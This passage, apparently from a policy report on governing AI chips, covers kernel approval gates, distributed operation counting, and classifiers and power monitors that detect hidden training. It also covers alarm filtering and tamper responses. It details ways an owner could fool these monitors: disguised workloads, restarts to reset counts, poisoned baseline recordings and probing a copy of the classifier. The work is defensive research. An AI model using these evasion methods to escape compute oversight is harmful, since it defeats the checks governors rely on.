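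5. The gate makes the 12 writes itself, with the start command last.

Holding back the whole job matters because pieces of approved jobs can be combined into an unapproved one. In a software model, El-Hadedy joined the beginning of one approved job to the end of another. A gate that checked each write separately started an unapproved job in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts, though also requiring consecutive numbering prevented this. A gate that checked the whole job released nothing.

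The hardware test used an FPGA chip running the matrix multiplications of a small language model. The gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 bad ones (12,600 altered and 2,100 repeated). El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the release logic behaves correctly for every possible input, provided the encryption circuit works. Starting a sealed job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, and the extra time was 0.5% to 1.4% of the job's duration.

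In a training cluster, most of the burden would fall on the authority. If each of 100,000 chips ran 10 kernels a second, the authority would have to issue a million approvals a second, and El-Hadedy didn't measure how long it takes to issue one. The authority would also have to decide which jobs to approve. It could count operations from the matrix sizes, since multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes about 2×M×N×K operations, but it couldn't necessarily tell from the sizes whether the multiplication was part of training. The gate also has serious gaps when the owner has the chip, because it doesn't protect against physical attack and a reset erases its key and its record of used approvals.

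### Counting operations across a cluster

A compute cap needs a less detailed record than a full compute graph, namely how many operations could have contributed to a result. Petrie and Aarne propose a distributed count that each interlock could keep as data moves around the cluster:

1. Each chip switches off long enough to erase its memory, then starts again.
2. Its interlock creates a random session ID and sets that session's count to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
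3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session that has contributed so far, with a count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If it already has an entry for a session, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

The total for a result is the sum of the entries. A single running total would be simpler, but it would count the same work repeatedly. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If chip A then added B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations when the two chips had done only 3,000.

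| Event | Single running total | Separate count for each chip |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives the result and does 1,000 | B has 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000, total 3,000 |

With a running total, chip A counts its own 2,000 operations twice, and the error grows with every exchange. Even if the two chips did no more work, the total would pass 10^26 after little more than a hundred further messages between them. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, so a running total would be useless.

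The logs would be fairly small. A session ID takes 16 bytes and a count takes 12, so entries for a million chips take 28 MB. The count needs more than eight bytes because a chip doing 4×10^14 operations a second would overflow an eight-byte counter in under 13 hours. One extra bit per entry, to mark whether the source is a chip or outside data, adds about 0.1 MB. Petrie and Aarne's figure of roughly 30 MB is therefore right if nearly all the sources are chips. An entry for outside data needs a 32-byte hash. If it also has a 12-byte field for the amount of data, a million such entries would take 44 MB.

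Petrie and Aarne consider a 30 MB log insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips usually send each other. But the log goes in front of every message, so its relative overhead depends on the message's size. It adds 3% to a 1 GB message but quadruples a 10 MB one. In the example cluster the log would be only 2.8 MB, and intermediate devices could shorten it further by summarising groups of chips.

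A chip that sends its output as a continuous stream could do more work after sending the log and include the results at the end of the stream. The interlock would therefore add an allowance for further operations to the log in advance, and stop the stream if the chip exceeded it. The allowance makes the count slightly too high, but the error doesn't accumulate, because other chips keep the highest count rather than adding them.

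The method can also overcount because it includes everything a chip has done since it was last switched on, even work unrelated to the result. If all 100,000 chips spent a week answering customers' questions and then began training without a restart, they would start with 2.4×10^25 operations in the log, almost a quarter of the cap. The method can also undercount, because work that never leads to a message leaves no trace on other chips. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts at generating worked solutions for a model to learn from. The calculation depends on each interlock having a reliable count for its own chip, which is still an unsolved problem.

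### Why outside data needs an audit or a delay

An owner could evade the count by taking data out of the cluster and bringing it back in. The example company could stop its run just below 10^26 operations, save the model, restart the chips and load it as ordinary outside data. The new log would begin at zero. The company could also split one large run between two supposedly unrelated clusters.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring either an audit or a delay for outside data. For an audit, the interlock would log the hash and size of all incoming data. An auditor would later confirm that they had inspected data with the same hash. The inspection might involve checking random samples to see whether people had produced the data. A small amount of data could come in unexplained as long as the interlock kept a running record of it. This allowance would have to be small compared with the size of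 a trained model, which can be hundreds of gigabytes.

For a delay, an auditor would only have to confirm that the hash existed some time ago. A public blockchain could provide the same evidence. Petrie and Aarne consider a cap of 10^26 operations with a three-month delay, and calculate that reaching 10^27 would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. They count one restart too many, because ten runs of 10^26 have only nine waits between them, which add up to 27 months. The runs themselves, at 29 days each on the example cluster, would bring the total to about 36 months. After the cut to 3×10^25, reaching 10^27 would take 34 runs and 33 waits, or more than eight years of waiting.

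With 29-day runs and three-month delays, the company could still keep its cluster almost fully occupied by training four models in rotation. The delay would make each model late without wasting much computing power, so it would matter most to an owner racing competitors.

Splitting a run between clusters is easier to prevent, because chips that train a model together must exchange results quickly. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of a few seconds might be enough, and the interlock could impose it by holding incoming data in a buffer. A fast network card can handle 100 GB a second, so a three-second delay at that rate would need a 300 GB buffer, although outside data presumably arrives much more slowly.

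A delay of several months would be impractical for a chip that serves users, so live data would need an audit or an allowance.

### How well classifiers recognise training

Automatic classification is the only one of the four approaches with substantial experimental evidence. Ansari rated it currently deployable where operators cooperate, and several researchers have since tested it against owners who disguise their work.

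In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, each taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to distinguish training from other work. It was 98.2% accurate. The readings contain no model weights or training data, so the loss of privacy is small.

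The false-positive rate was 3.06%. At that rate, if all 100,000 chips in the example were doing permitted work, the classifier would label about 3,060 of them as training at any given moment. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a wrongly flagged company could clear itself without revealing its real work by demonstrating the same false alarm on a different, harmless job.

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained the classifier with the new examples. They also tested how well the retrained classifier detected each tactic when they left that tactic out of its training data.

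| Disguise | Detected before retraining | Detected after retraining on that tactic | Detected after retraining on other tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Mixing training with ordinary use of the model | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| Combining tactics on one chip | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
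| Spreading the disguise over several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Exploiting full knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

These results suggest that frequent updates are necessary, since a classifier that detects nearly all familiar tactics can miss most uses of a new one. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary use of a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA adjusts an existing model, so it is less of a threat to a cap meant for the largest training runs than the 43% figure may suggest. The classifier did much better in the tests on several chips, which are more relevant to such a cap. But those tests used at most eight chips, and nobody knows whether the result holds for 100,000.

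All of this depends on the readings being genuine. The owner's software can normally report false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say a real system would need a protected way to read the counters, signed readings and secure boot for the monitoring software. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, explores signals that don't rely on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters, such as changes in how long operations and memory accesses take. These signals indicate how heavily a chip is being used, but a governor would need more information than that.

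Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own readings. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, ordinary use of AI models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The most recognisable sign of training was a brief dip in power caused by the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's weights.

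They tried four disguises, leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier still detected three of them at least 99% of the time, but it detected the mixture of LoRA and ordinary use only 48–88% of the time. Checking for the power dip as well raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch the example company's 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days.

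### Comparing the work with a declaration

A classifier trained in one laboratory may do badly elsewhere. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from the same type of chip. The one trained on disguises caught all three runs that hid training alongside permitted work, but it also mistook every recording of a model reading its prompts for training. The one without that training mislabelled only 2.4% of those recordings, but it completely missed one of the three hidden runs. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, since Kimpson sampled the current much more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp did.

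In Kimpson's own method, the owner declares what the chip will do, the inspector records the current that the chip draws during that work, and the monitor later flags any current that doesn't match. The method needs no examples of training or disguises because it doesn't try to recognise training. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared work, although 47 of them began while an earlier alarm was still on. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and did declared AI work for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate in a busy data centre could be much higher.

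An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor flagged non-AI programs almost constantly, as it should, but it couldn't distinguish them from training.

The method depends on honest recordings of the declared work. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of work, the monitor usually raises an alarm whenever the chip does it, which reveals the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can fail without raising an alarm. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a set of 340 declared recordings would exceed it. Adding 18 five-second recordings of training to that set, 90 seconds in total, raised the threshold enough to hide one of the disguised runs completely. Testing the monitor with an ordinary training run wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of that. Every update that permits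 a new kind of work would need new recordings, which would give the owner another chance to corrupt them.

Power measurements are worse at showing how much hidden work took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the numbers involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner could do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on something else. The energy limit on hidden operations is

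[(r_high − r_low) × D + E] ÷ r_hidden,

where D is the number of declared operations, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that each could plausibly take, E is the uncertainty about energy used for other purposes, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the lower of the two limits applies.

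On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 1.16 times what the machine could have done at full speed in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is deliberately cautious, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy did hide work equal to at least 0.41 of full capacity. The limit fell to 0.059 if the inspector could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions.

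Suppose these fractions apply to the example cluster, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. If the company could hide 0.41 of the cluster's capacity, it would reach 10^26 undeclared operations in about 28 days, roughly as fast as a normal run. If it could hide only 0.059, it would take about 196 days. A power meter could therefore help enforce a cap if the inspector could also repeat the declared work, but it would not be enough alone.

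### Reading old logs with a new classifier

If the chip keeps its readings, a field update can expose past breaches as well as future ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest running each revised classifier over older logs. An owner who disguised a training run well enough to fool today's classifier would then have to worry that any later version might detect it, which matters most to an adversary trying to stay covert.

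Rahman and Tajdari's existing classifier detected only about half of the runs that mixed training with ordinary use of the model. After they retrained it on examples of that tactic, it detected all of them. A governor who learned about the tactic a year late could still find the earlier runs if the logs were complete and authentic.

Storing readings taken once a second would be fairly easy. Nine four-byte readings a second come to about 3 MB a day for each chip, or 114,000 GB a year for the whole cluster. Recordings of the current are far larger. Kimpson's equipment took about 200,000 two-byte samples a second, or 35 GB a day for one chip, so a governor would probably have to keep only summaries, which might not contain the information a future classifier needed.

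Running a new classifier over a year of logs could also produce many false accusations, and a company might no longer have the code or data to clear itself. The governor would have to apply the rules in force at the time of each run, so the log should record which policy that was. For example, cutting the cap to 3×10^25 operations doesn't turn last year's run of 5×10^25 into a breach.

An owner who can examine the classifier can keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passes. In their last round, Rahman and Tajdari ran a copy of the classifier alongside the disguised job. They trained only while the copy gave a low probability of training, and switched to other work when the probability rose. Such tactics evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep it secret from a state. Some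 agreements would also require open rules so that all sides could trust them. Rechecking old logs does little to stop an owner who no longer cares about getting caught.

The distributed operation count depends much less on secrecy. To cheat it, an owner who knows exactly how it works still has to falsify a chip's local count, break the encryption or the enclosure, or disguise earlier results as outside data. The method of random recomputation can also be public, as long as the owner can't predict which operations the guarantee processor will repeat.

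## How alarms are filtered and what response follows

When a detector gives a suspicious reading, the chip has to ignore it, record it or act on it. Proposals for AI chips give few details of this step. The fullest public account comes from OpenTitan, an open-source design for a small security chip that serves as a root of trust. The design has been manufactured, and Petrie and Aarne suggest it as a possible starting point for a guarantee processor, though it isn't an AI chip and has no rules about training.

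### An alert's path through OpenTitan

OpenTitan's alert handler collects warnings from the rest of the chip. The documented version accepts 64 different alerts. The *Alert Handler Technical Specification* tells designers to reserve alerts for events that they expect never to happen and that might be signs of an attack. Examples are corrupted memory, illegal requests to the encryption circuits, and abnormal voltage or temperature.

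An alert goes through the following steps:

1. A sensor or other circuit sends the alert to the handler.
2. The handler looks up the alert's class, which is A, B, C or D. The classes have no fixed meaning, but the specification suggests grouping alerts that are similarly serious and cause false alarms about equally often.
3. The handler interrupts the processor, whose software can find out which alert occurred, deal with the cause and clear the interrupt.
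4. A counter for the class goes up by one. Once the counter has reached its limit, the next alert starts the escalation. With a limit of 15, the 16th alert starts it, and with a limit of 0, the first one does.
5. A timer can also run from the moment of the interrupt. If the software hasn't cleared the interrupt when the time is up, escalation starts even if the counter is far below its limit. This covers the case where an attacker has crashed the processor.
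6. Escalation goes through up to four phases. Each phase has a programmable length and normally triggers one action.

The design lets whoever builds the chip choose the actions. According to OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Shutdown Module*, in phase 0 the first silicon sends the processor an interrupt it can't ignore, then it wipes secrets in phase 1, enters a "virtual scrap" state in phase 2 and resets in phase 3.

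OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* gives an example in which the phases last 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million clock cycles. At an assumed clock speed of 100 MHz, the reset would come about 1.1 milliseconds after escalation began. The timers are 32 bits wide, so at that speed a phase could last at most 43 seconds. Even with every timer at its maximum, the chip would reset within three minutes of the first alert. That gives software time to recover, but a regulator who wanted a person to confirm the alarm before the last phase would need much longer timers.

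Virtual scrap lasts only until someone switches the chip's power off and on again. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for the life-cycle controller, the circuit that enters this state, explains that the chip disables its outputs as a retired chip would, but the controller writes nothing to permanent memory.

Software can stop an escalation by clearing the class's counter, unless the firmware has locked that option. On a governed AI chip, the owner might control the software, so the firmware would have to lock that option for any alert the owner had a reason to clear.

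For urgent alerts, OpenTitan's *Programmer's Guide* describes a fast track with a very low limit and the necessary action in phase 0. The signal then takes at least 4 clock cycles (40 nanoseconds at 100 MHz) to get from the sensor to the circuit that acts, or at least 6 to 8 cycles if the sensor has a separate clock of the same speed. The guide sets the limit to 1, but by the rule in step 4, a chip with that limit would wait for a second alert, so the correct value appears to be 0.

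Alarms about the clock itself need a separate circuit, because the handler can't count cycles if an attacker has stopped the clock.

### Self-tests and locked settings

An attacker might try to disconnect a sensor instead of avoiding it. OpenTitan sends each alert over a pair of wires that should always carry opposite values, and the handler raises another alert if the values match. The handler also sends test signals (pings) at random intervals and raises an alert if a sensor doesn't respond in time.

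OpenTitan's documentation gives the interval between pings as a few microseconds, but it also describes a timer that sends about 16 pings in 500,000 cycles, or one every 0.3 milliseconds at 100 MHz. Half of the pings test the lines to the response circuits, and the rest go to randomly chosen sensors. If all sensors are equally likely to be chosen, each of the 64 alert lines gets a ping about every 40 milliseconds. An attacker who froze a sensor without disturbing its wires would have roughly that long before the handler detected it.

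The response circuits also monitor the handler. If they go too long without a ping, they carry out their actions and continue until the next reset. They do the same if their incoming wires stop carrying opposite values. The handler keeps duplicate copies of its escalation counters, and an impossible value in one of them triggers every response at once. In general, OpenTitan treats a possible failure of its alarm system as an attack.

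A sensor that is asleep to save power can't answer a ping, and the missing answer would normally cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the handler receives a signal showing which parts of the chip are asleep, and it ignores missing answers and alerts from those parts. According to the guide, software can put some encryption circuits to sleep, which also silences their alerts. A governed chip would have to prevent the owner's software from putting a detector to sleep.

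All alerts are off when the chip starts. Trusted firmware then enables them, assigns their classes, sets the limits and timers, and locks the settings. No software can change a locked setting until the next reset. The handler pings only alerts that are enabled and locked, so it doesn't raise false alarms while the firmware is still configuring them.

This lock stops software that runs later from changing the limits, but new firmware can set different limits the next time the chip starts. Anyone who can get the chip to accept new firmware can therefore change the filter.

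### False alarms in a large cluster

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that false alerts from tamper-responsive enclosures could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips, even if they are rare on any single chip. Petrie and Aarne list rare false positives as a design goal but don't say how rare they should be. The error rates below are invented to show the scale of the problem.

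Suppose each chip has one false alarm every ten years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then have

100,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 27 false alarms a day,

or nearly 800 during the 29-day run in the example. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne report that Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 54 a day anyway, and the false alarms would add half as many again.

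That many false alarms might be tolerable if each one only meant restarting the job from a saved copy. If each one destroyed the chip, the owner would lose about 10,000 chips a year, a tenth of the cluster. To keep the loss to 100 chips a year, each chip would have to average 1,000 years between false alarms. Showing in advance that a design was this reliable would be hard, because a trial of 1,000 chips would produce only about one false alarm a year.

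Reaching even one false alarm in ten years takes some filtering. A sensor that takes 1,000 readings a second takes 86.4 million a day. If one reading in a million is wrong, and each wrong reading causes an alarm, every chip has 86 false alarms a day. A simple remedy is to require several bad readings in a row. If the errors are independent, the number of false alarms per chip per day is roughly

86.4 million × p^k,

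where p is the chance that one reading is wrong and k is the number of consecutive bad readings required.

| Bad readings required in a row | False alarms per chip per day | False alarms across 100,000 chips | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 8.6 million a day | None |
| 2 | About 10^-4 | About 9 a day | 1 millisecond |
| 3 | About 10^-10 | About one every 300 years | 2 milliseconds |

OpenTitan's class counters, by contrast, count alerts since software last cleared them, however far apart the alerts were. With 86 false alerts a day, a limit of 15 would trigger escalation in about four and a half hours unless software kept clearing the counter. A sensor also repeats its alert for as long as the cause lasts, so one persistent fault could fill the counter within microseconds. The sensor would therefore have to test for consecutive readings before sending an alert to the handler.

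A delay of 2 milliseconds shouldn't matter for a temperature alarm, because a chip takes much longer than that to heat up. But it could make the filter useless against a brief voltage glitch timed to disrupt the signature check in secure boot. The glitch might produce only one bad reading, or fall between two readings and produce none. A glitch alarm would need a faster sensor and something like OpenTitan's fast track.

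### When bad readings have a common cause

The figure of one false alarm every 300 years depends on the errors being independent. Errors from random electrical noise may be nearly independent, but those from a faulty power supply are not. If the supply voltage drops for 5 milliseconds, the sensor takes about five bad readings in a row, and the filter raises the alarm. If each chip had one such drop a year, the cluster would have about 274 false alarms a day, whether the filter required two bad readings or four.

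Adding these events to the formula gives

86.4 million × p^k + c,

where c is the number of lasting disturbances per chip per day. Increasing k soon makes the first part negligible, but it doesn't reduce c unless the filter waits longer than the disturbances last.

Chips also share power and cooling. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, for example, holds 72 liquid-cooled chips. If a pump failed and the rack overheated for a minute, each temperature sensor would take 60,000 bad readings. Requiring similar readings from neighbouring chips wouldn't filter these out, because those chips would be overheating too. Adding sensors to the same chip wouldn't help either if they all reacted to the same fault.

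A filter could treat simultaneous alarms differently from isolated ones, since 72 identical voltage drops are more likely to come from one bad power supply than from 72 attacks. But the owner controls the power supply, so if the filter ignored any disturbance that affected a whole rack, the owner could create one to hide an attack on a single chip. It would probably be safer to halt the whole rack until the readings returned to normal and someone had inspected it.

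Combining the chip's detectors involves a similar trade-off. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't stop the response by defeating a single sensor. But a chip with ten such sensors, each giving one false alarm every ten years, would average one false alarm a year. Requiring two kinds of detector to agree, such as a mesh and a radio sensor, would prevent most of these alarms, but an attacker would then have to defeat only one of the two.

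Putting more chips in one enclosure makes losses less frequent but larger. If each 72-chip rack had one enclosure with a false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have one alarm every two or three days. Each alarm would affect 72 chips, so the average loss would still be 27 chips a day.

### Responses from a log entry to a destroyed chip

The table lists the main proposed responses roughly in order of severity. In the last column, the judgments about which methods of permanent destruction suit existing chips are what Petrie and Aarne think. The other entries in that column are inferences from how each response would work.

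| Response | What it does | Can anyone undo it? | Could it be added to existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Stores a signed record | There is nothing to undo | Probably, with software or firmware |
| Report | Tells the governor about the alarm | The chip keeps working | Probably, with software or firmware |
| Slow | Limits arithmetic, memory use or communication | Yes | Perhaps, with new firmware or a new network card |
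| Halt | Stops all work | Yes | Perhaps, with new firmware or a new network card |
| Refuse a licence | Stops or slows the chip when its current licence runs out | Yes, with a new licence | Perhaps, with the manufacturer's firmware |
| Erase keys | Removes secrets that the chip needs to start, decrypt data or sign statements | Only if someone can install new keys | Perhaps, with an added enclosure |
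| Overvoltage | Burns out critical circuits | No | Yes |
| Antifuses | Permanently changes connections throughout the chip | No | No |
| Nanothermite | Destroys parts of the chip with heat | No | Unclear |

OpenTitan can freeze a snapshot showing which alerts occurred and how far each class had escalated. This keeps the original cause on record even if the response sets off further alerts.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could report its status by regularly sending an "all OK" signal. Inspectors would investigate any chip that failed to send one, so an attacker who silenced a chip would attract attention. But ordinary faults would also cause missed signals. If each of the 54 daily interruptions estimated above stopped one chip from sending its signal, then every day inspectors would have to investigate 54 chips that no one had tampered with.

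*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes "throttling actions" that limit a single capability, such as memory transfers, without slowing the rest. It also proposes an adjustable cap on how many chips can communicate with each other. This would be a good way to limit large training runs, since the chips could still do small jobs. A general slowdown has a much broader effect. At 1% of normal speed, as in the RAND licensing proposal, the 29-day run would take about eight years.

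Companies already use some responses of this kind. Intel's On Demand system, for example, requires customers to buy licences that unlock certain chip functions.

Refusing to renew a licence takes effect more slowly than halting the chip. If each licence allowed a chip in the example to do 10^21 operations, the owner could keep using it for up to 29 days after the governor decided not to renew the licence.

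Commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. This protects secrets but doesn't necessarily stop an AI chip from working. A chip that has lost only its signing key can't produce a valid attestation, but it can still multiply matrices. Erasing a key disables the chip only if that key unlocks something essential, such as the chip's firmware or the calibration values for its connections.

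Petrie and Aarne point out that if chips rely on encrypted firmware, an attacker would need only one working copy to restart every captured chip, and one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Calibration values that differ from chip to chip would be harder to replace, although an attacker with the tuning procedure could work them out again.

The permanent methods physically damage or alter the chip:

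- For overvoltage, capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical circuits when the chip detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing designs, because it needs only simple additional circuits and no change to the main chip.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start out disconnected and become permanently connected when a high voltage passes through them. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them throughout the chip and make it work only if they had a particular pattern. Tampering would change the pattern. This requires deep changes to the chip's design, so it isn't suitable for retrofitting.
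- Nanothermite is a thin layer of reactive particles on the surface of the silicon. A small electrical pulse ignites it, and the heat destroys the circuits underneath. Petrie and Aarne call this approach more experimental.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also mentions acid and a material that expands when heated and shatters the chip. It notes that researchers haven't yet extensively tested existing anti-tamper techniques on high-performance AI chips.

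### Broken rules and broken enclosures

A broken training rule rarely requires an instant response. In the example, the cluster takes about 694 hours to reach the cap, so it performs 0.14% of the permitted operations each hour. A governor could spend several hours checking an alarm without letting the run go far past the limit.

Checking also matters because classifiers make mistakes. At the false-positive rate Rahman and Tajdari measured, an owner who had broken no rules would immediately lose about 3% of the cluster if every chip labelled as training were destroyed.

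The chip should therefore log and report a suspected breach of a training rule, then slow down or halt if the evidence is strong. If the owner refuses to cooperate, the governor could withhold the next licence. Petrie and Aarne likewise want enforcement to be non-destructive. A halt can only prevent future work, so if a new classifier finds a breach in last year's logs, the chip can do little more than report it.

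A chip may have only milliseconds to respond to tampering, because an attacker who gets through the enclosure could copy the keys or disable the alarm. The right response depends on what the attacker wants and whether they mind getting caught.

To protect confidential data, Petrie and Aarne recommend deleting all data and keys and making sure that someone learns of the tampering. The same response should be enough against a covert adversary who wants to keep giving the governor false reports. Without the keys, the chip can't sign those reports, and the missing "all OK" signal would prompt an inspection.

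An openly adversarial owner wouldn't care about the inspection and could take as long as necessary to revive a halted chip. They could also end a state like OpenTitan's virtual scrap by switching the power off and on. The case for destruction is strong only in this setting, and only if the detector almost never gives a false alarm.

One compromise is to respond in phases, as OpenTitan does. A broken mesh could immediately halt the chip and erase its keys, but destroy the chip only if a second detector confirmed the attack a moment later. That would keep many false alarms from destroying the chip, but a fast attacker might have time to disable the destruction mechanism first.

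### Updatable limits and irreversible responses

A destructive response is much more dangerous if a field update can change what triggers it. Suppose the supply voltage normally drops by 4% whenever the cluster begins a training step, and the alarm triggers at a drop of 10%. A governor who wants to catch subtler attacks sends an update that lowers the threshold to 3%. Every chip then exceeds the threshold during its first training step after the update. Requiring three bad readings before the chip responds doesn't prevent this if the drop lasts longer than 2 milliseconds.

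If the alarm only halts the chips, the cluster stands idle until the governor corrects the limit. A one-day halt would lengthen the 29-day run by about 3%. If the alarm discharges the capacitors, the owner loses all 100,000 chips, and a corrected update cannot restore them.

| | Reversible response | Irreversible response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | False alarms interrupt chips, but the owner can restart them | False alarms destroy chips, usually one at a time |
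| Updatable limit | A bad update can stop every chip until someone corrects it | A bad update can destroy every chip at about the same time |

A fixed limit can also be wrong, but the manufacturer can test it before selling most of the chips, and an obvious mistake would probably show up in the first batch. An update can introduce a new mistake, all on the same day, to chips that have worked for years.

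If someone mistyped the new training cap as 3×10^15 operations instead of 3×10^25, a single chip would exceed it in 7.5 seconds.

A mistake can also make a limit too loose, as with the fast-track setting in OpenTitan's guide. The governor could correct the limit with another update, but an owner might exploit it first.

An update can also do harm without changing a security limit. In OpenTitan, the firmware sets how long the handler waits for an answer to a ping, and the right value depends on the speeds of the chip's clocks. If an update set the wait too short, working sensors would appear to have failed on every chip that installed it. OpenTitan tends to respond even when it is unclear whether something is wrong, which is reasonable when the chip can recover by restarting but would be reckless if the response destroyed the chip with nanothermite.

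Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a specified range might need fewer approvals than replacing the whole system. That makes sense for a training cap that triggers a log entry or a halt when exceeded. But the voltage at which a chip destroys itself is also a number, and changing it should need the strictest approval available, if anyone can change it at all.

Testing an update on a few chips, say 100, would quickly reveal the most obvious mistakes, such as a limit that every training step exceeds. It would be much less likely to reveal a rate of one false alarm per chip every ten years, because 100 chips would average more than a month between false alarms.

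Running the new limit on every chip with the response switched off would be more informative. OpenTitan allows this, since a class of alerts can still interrupt the processor when its escalation is off. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a week-long trial on 100,000 chips would produce about 190 false alarms without damaging anything. Checking whether the alarms were false would take some work, but the governor would have a good estimate of the error rate before turning the response on.

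Such trials protect against honest mistakes, but anyone who took control of the updates could skip the trials. The most reliable protection is to connect destructive responses only to detectors and limits that no update can change, and to use reversible responses for everything else. An update could then still stop the whole cluster, but it couldn't make the chips destroy themselves.

The drawback of this protection is that the governor couldn't adjust the fixed limit if the sensors became less accurate with age, or if attackers found a method that stayed just below it. Some chips might destroy themselves by mistake, and some attacks that an update could have stopped might succeed. Where owners are unlikely to attack the hardware openly, it would be better to leave out the destructive response.

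## Which parts can be reprogrammed after manufacture

A chip can store a policy in several parts, some of which are much easier to change after manufacture than others. A training cap of 10^26 operations is permanent if it is built into the circuits. If it is in the firmware, an update can lower it to 3×10^25 overnight, but an unauthorized person who controls the update can also raise it to 10^28.

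### From fixed circuits to programmable logic

The table lists these places roughly from hardest to easiest to change. "Write access" means that an attacker can make the chip accept new contents there. The entries are inferences from how each part works.

| Where the policy is | What a governor can alter | What an attacker with write access could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuits and read-only memory | Nothing | Nothing, short of physically editing the chip |
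| One-time fuses | Settings with unused fuses, once each | The same settings, permanently |
| Lockable registers | Limits, timers and responses, at each restart | The same settings, but only before the lock closes |
| Signed parameter file | Numbers such as the training cap | Any number that the firmware accepts |
| Firmware | How the chip counts, classifies and responds | All of that, including what the chip reports |
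| Programmable logic | The monitoring circuits themselves | Those circuits and their connections to detectors and responses |

*T-Edge* (2024), a design for trusted computing on chips that combine processors with programmable logic, relies on the two most permanent kinds of storage. Its boot code is in read-only memory that nobody can modify, and electronic fuses can provide memory that can be written only once.

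A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back, so a designer could use a row of fuses to make a cap that only gets stricter. Blowing the first fuse might cut the cap from 10^26 to 3×10^25, and blowing the second might cut it to 10^25. An attacker could tighten the cap, but neither the attacker nor the governor could loosen it, even if the original cut was a mistake.

Registers are the quickest to write, but they usually lose their contents when the chip restarts, so the firmware has to set and lock them again each time, as it does in OpenTitan.

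A parameter file is safer than firmware because it contains only numbers, and the firmware can reject any number outside a set range. If the firmware rejected every cap above 10^26, an attacker with a forged parameter file couldn't install a cap of 10^28. But an attacker who could replace the firmware could remove that check.

Programmable logic is useful when firmware would be too slow. *ECOLogic* (2025) proposes embedding a small area of it in ordinary chips, partly so that their hardware security monitors can be updated in the field. But an attacker who could load a new configuration might cause errors in the guarantee processor by placing power-wasting circuits beside it, like those in Yao and colleagues' fault-detection experiment.

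### Fixed detectors and responses in a commercial chip

Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs have fixed detectors and fixed responses, with programmable logic between them. They aren't AI chips, and customers use the tamper features to protect their own products.

Microchip's *Tamper Detection Flags* lists 32 warning signals, three of which are reserved. One signal reports a break in a metal mesh above the circuits. Others report clock glitches, abnormal voltages, wrong passcodes and configuration files that fail authentication. Each signal has its own wire to the programmable logic, where the customer's design can ignore the warning, clear it or request a response. Microchip's *Tamper Detection and Tamper Responses* gives four possible responses:

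- Disable the chip's ordinary input and output pins.
- Lock the chip down, which activates every access lock and cancels any unlocking.
- Reset the chip.
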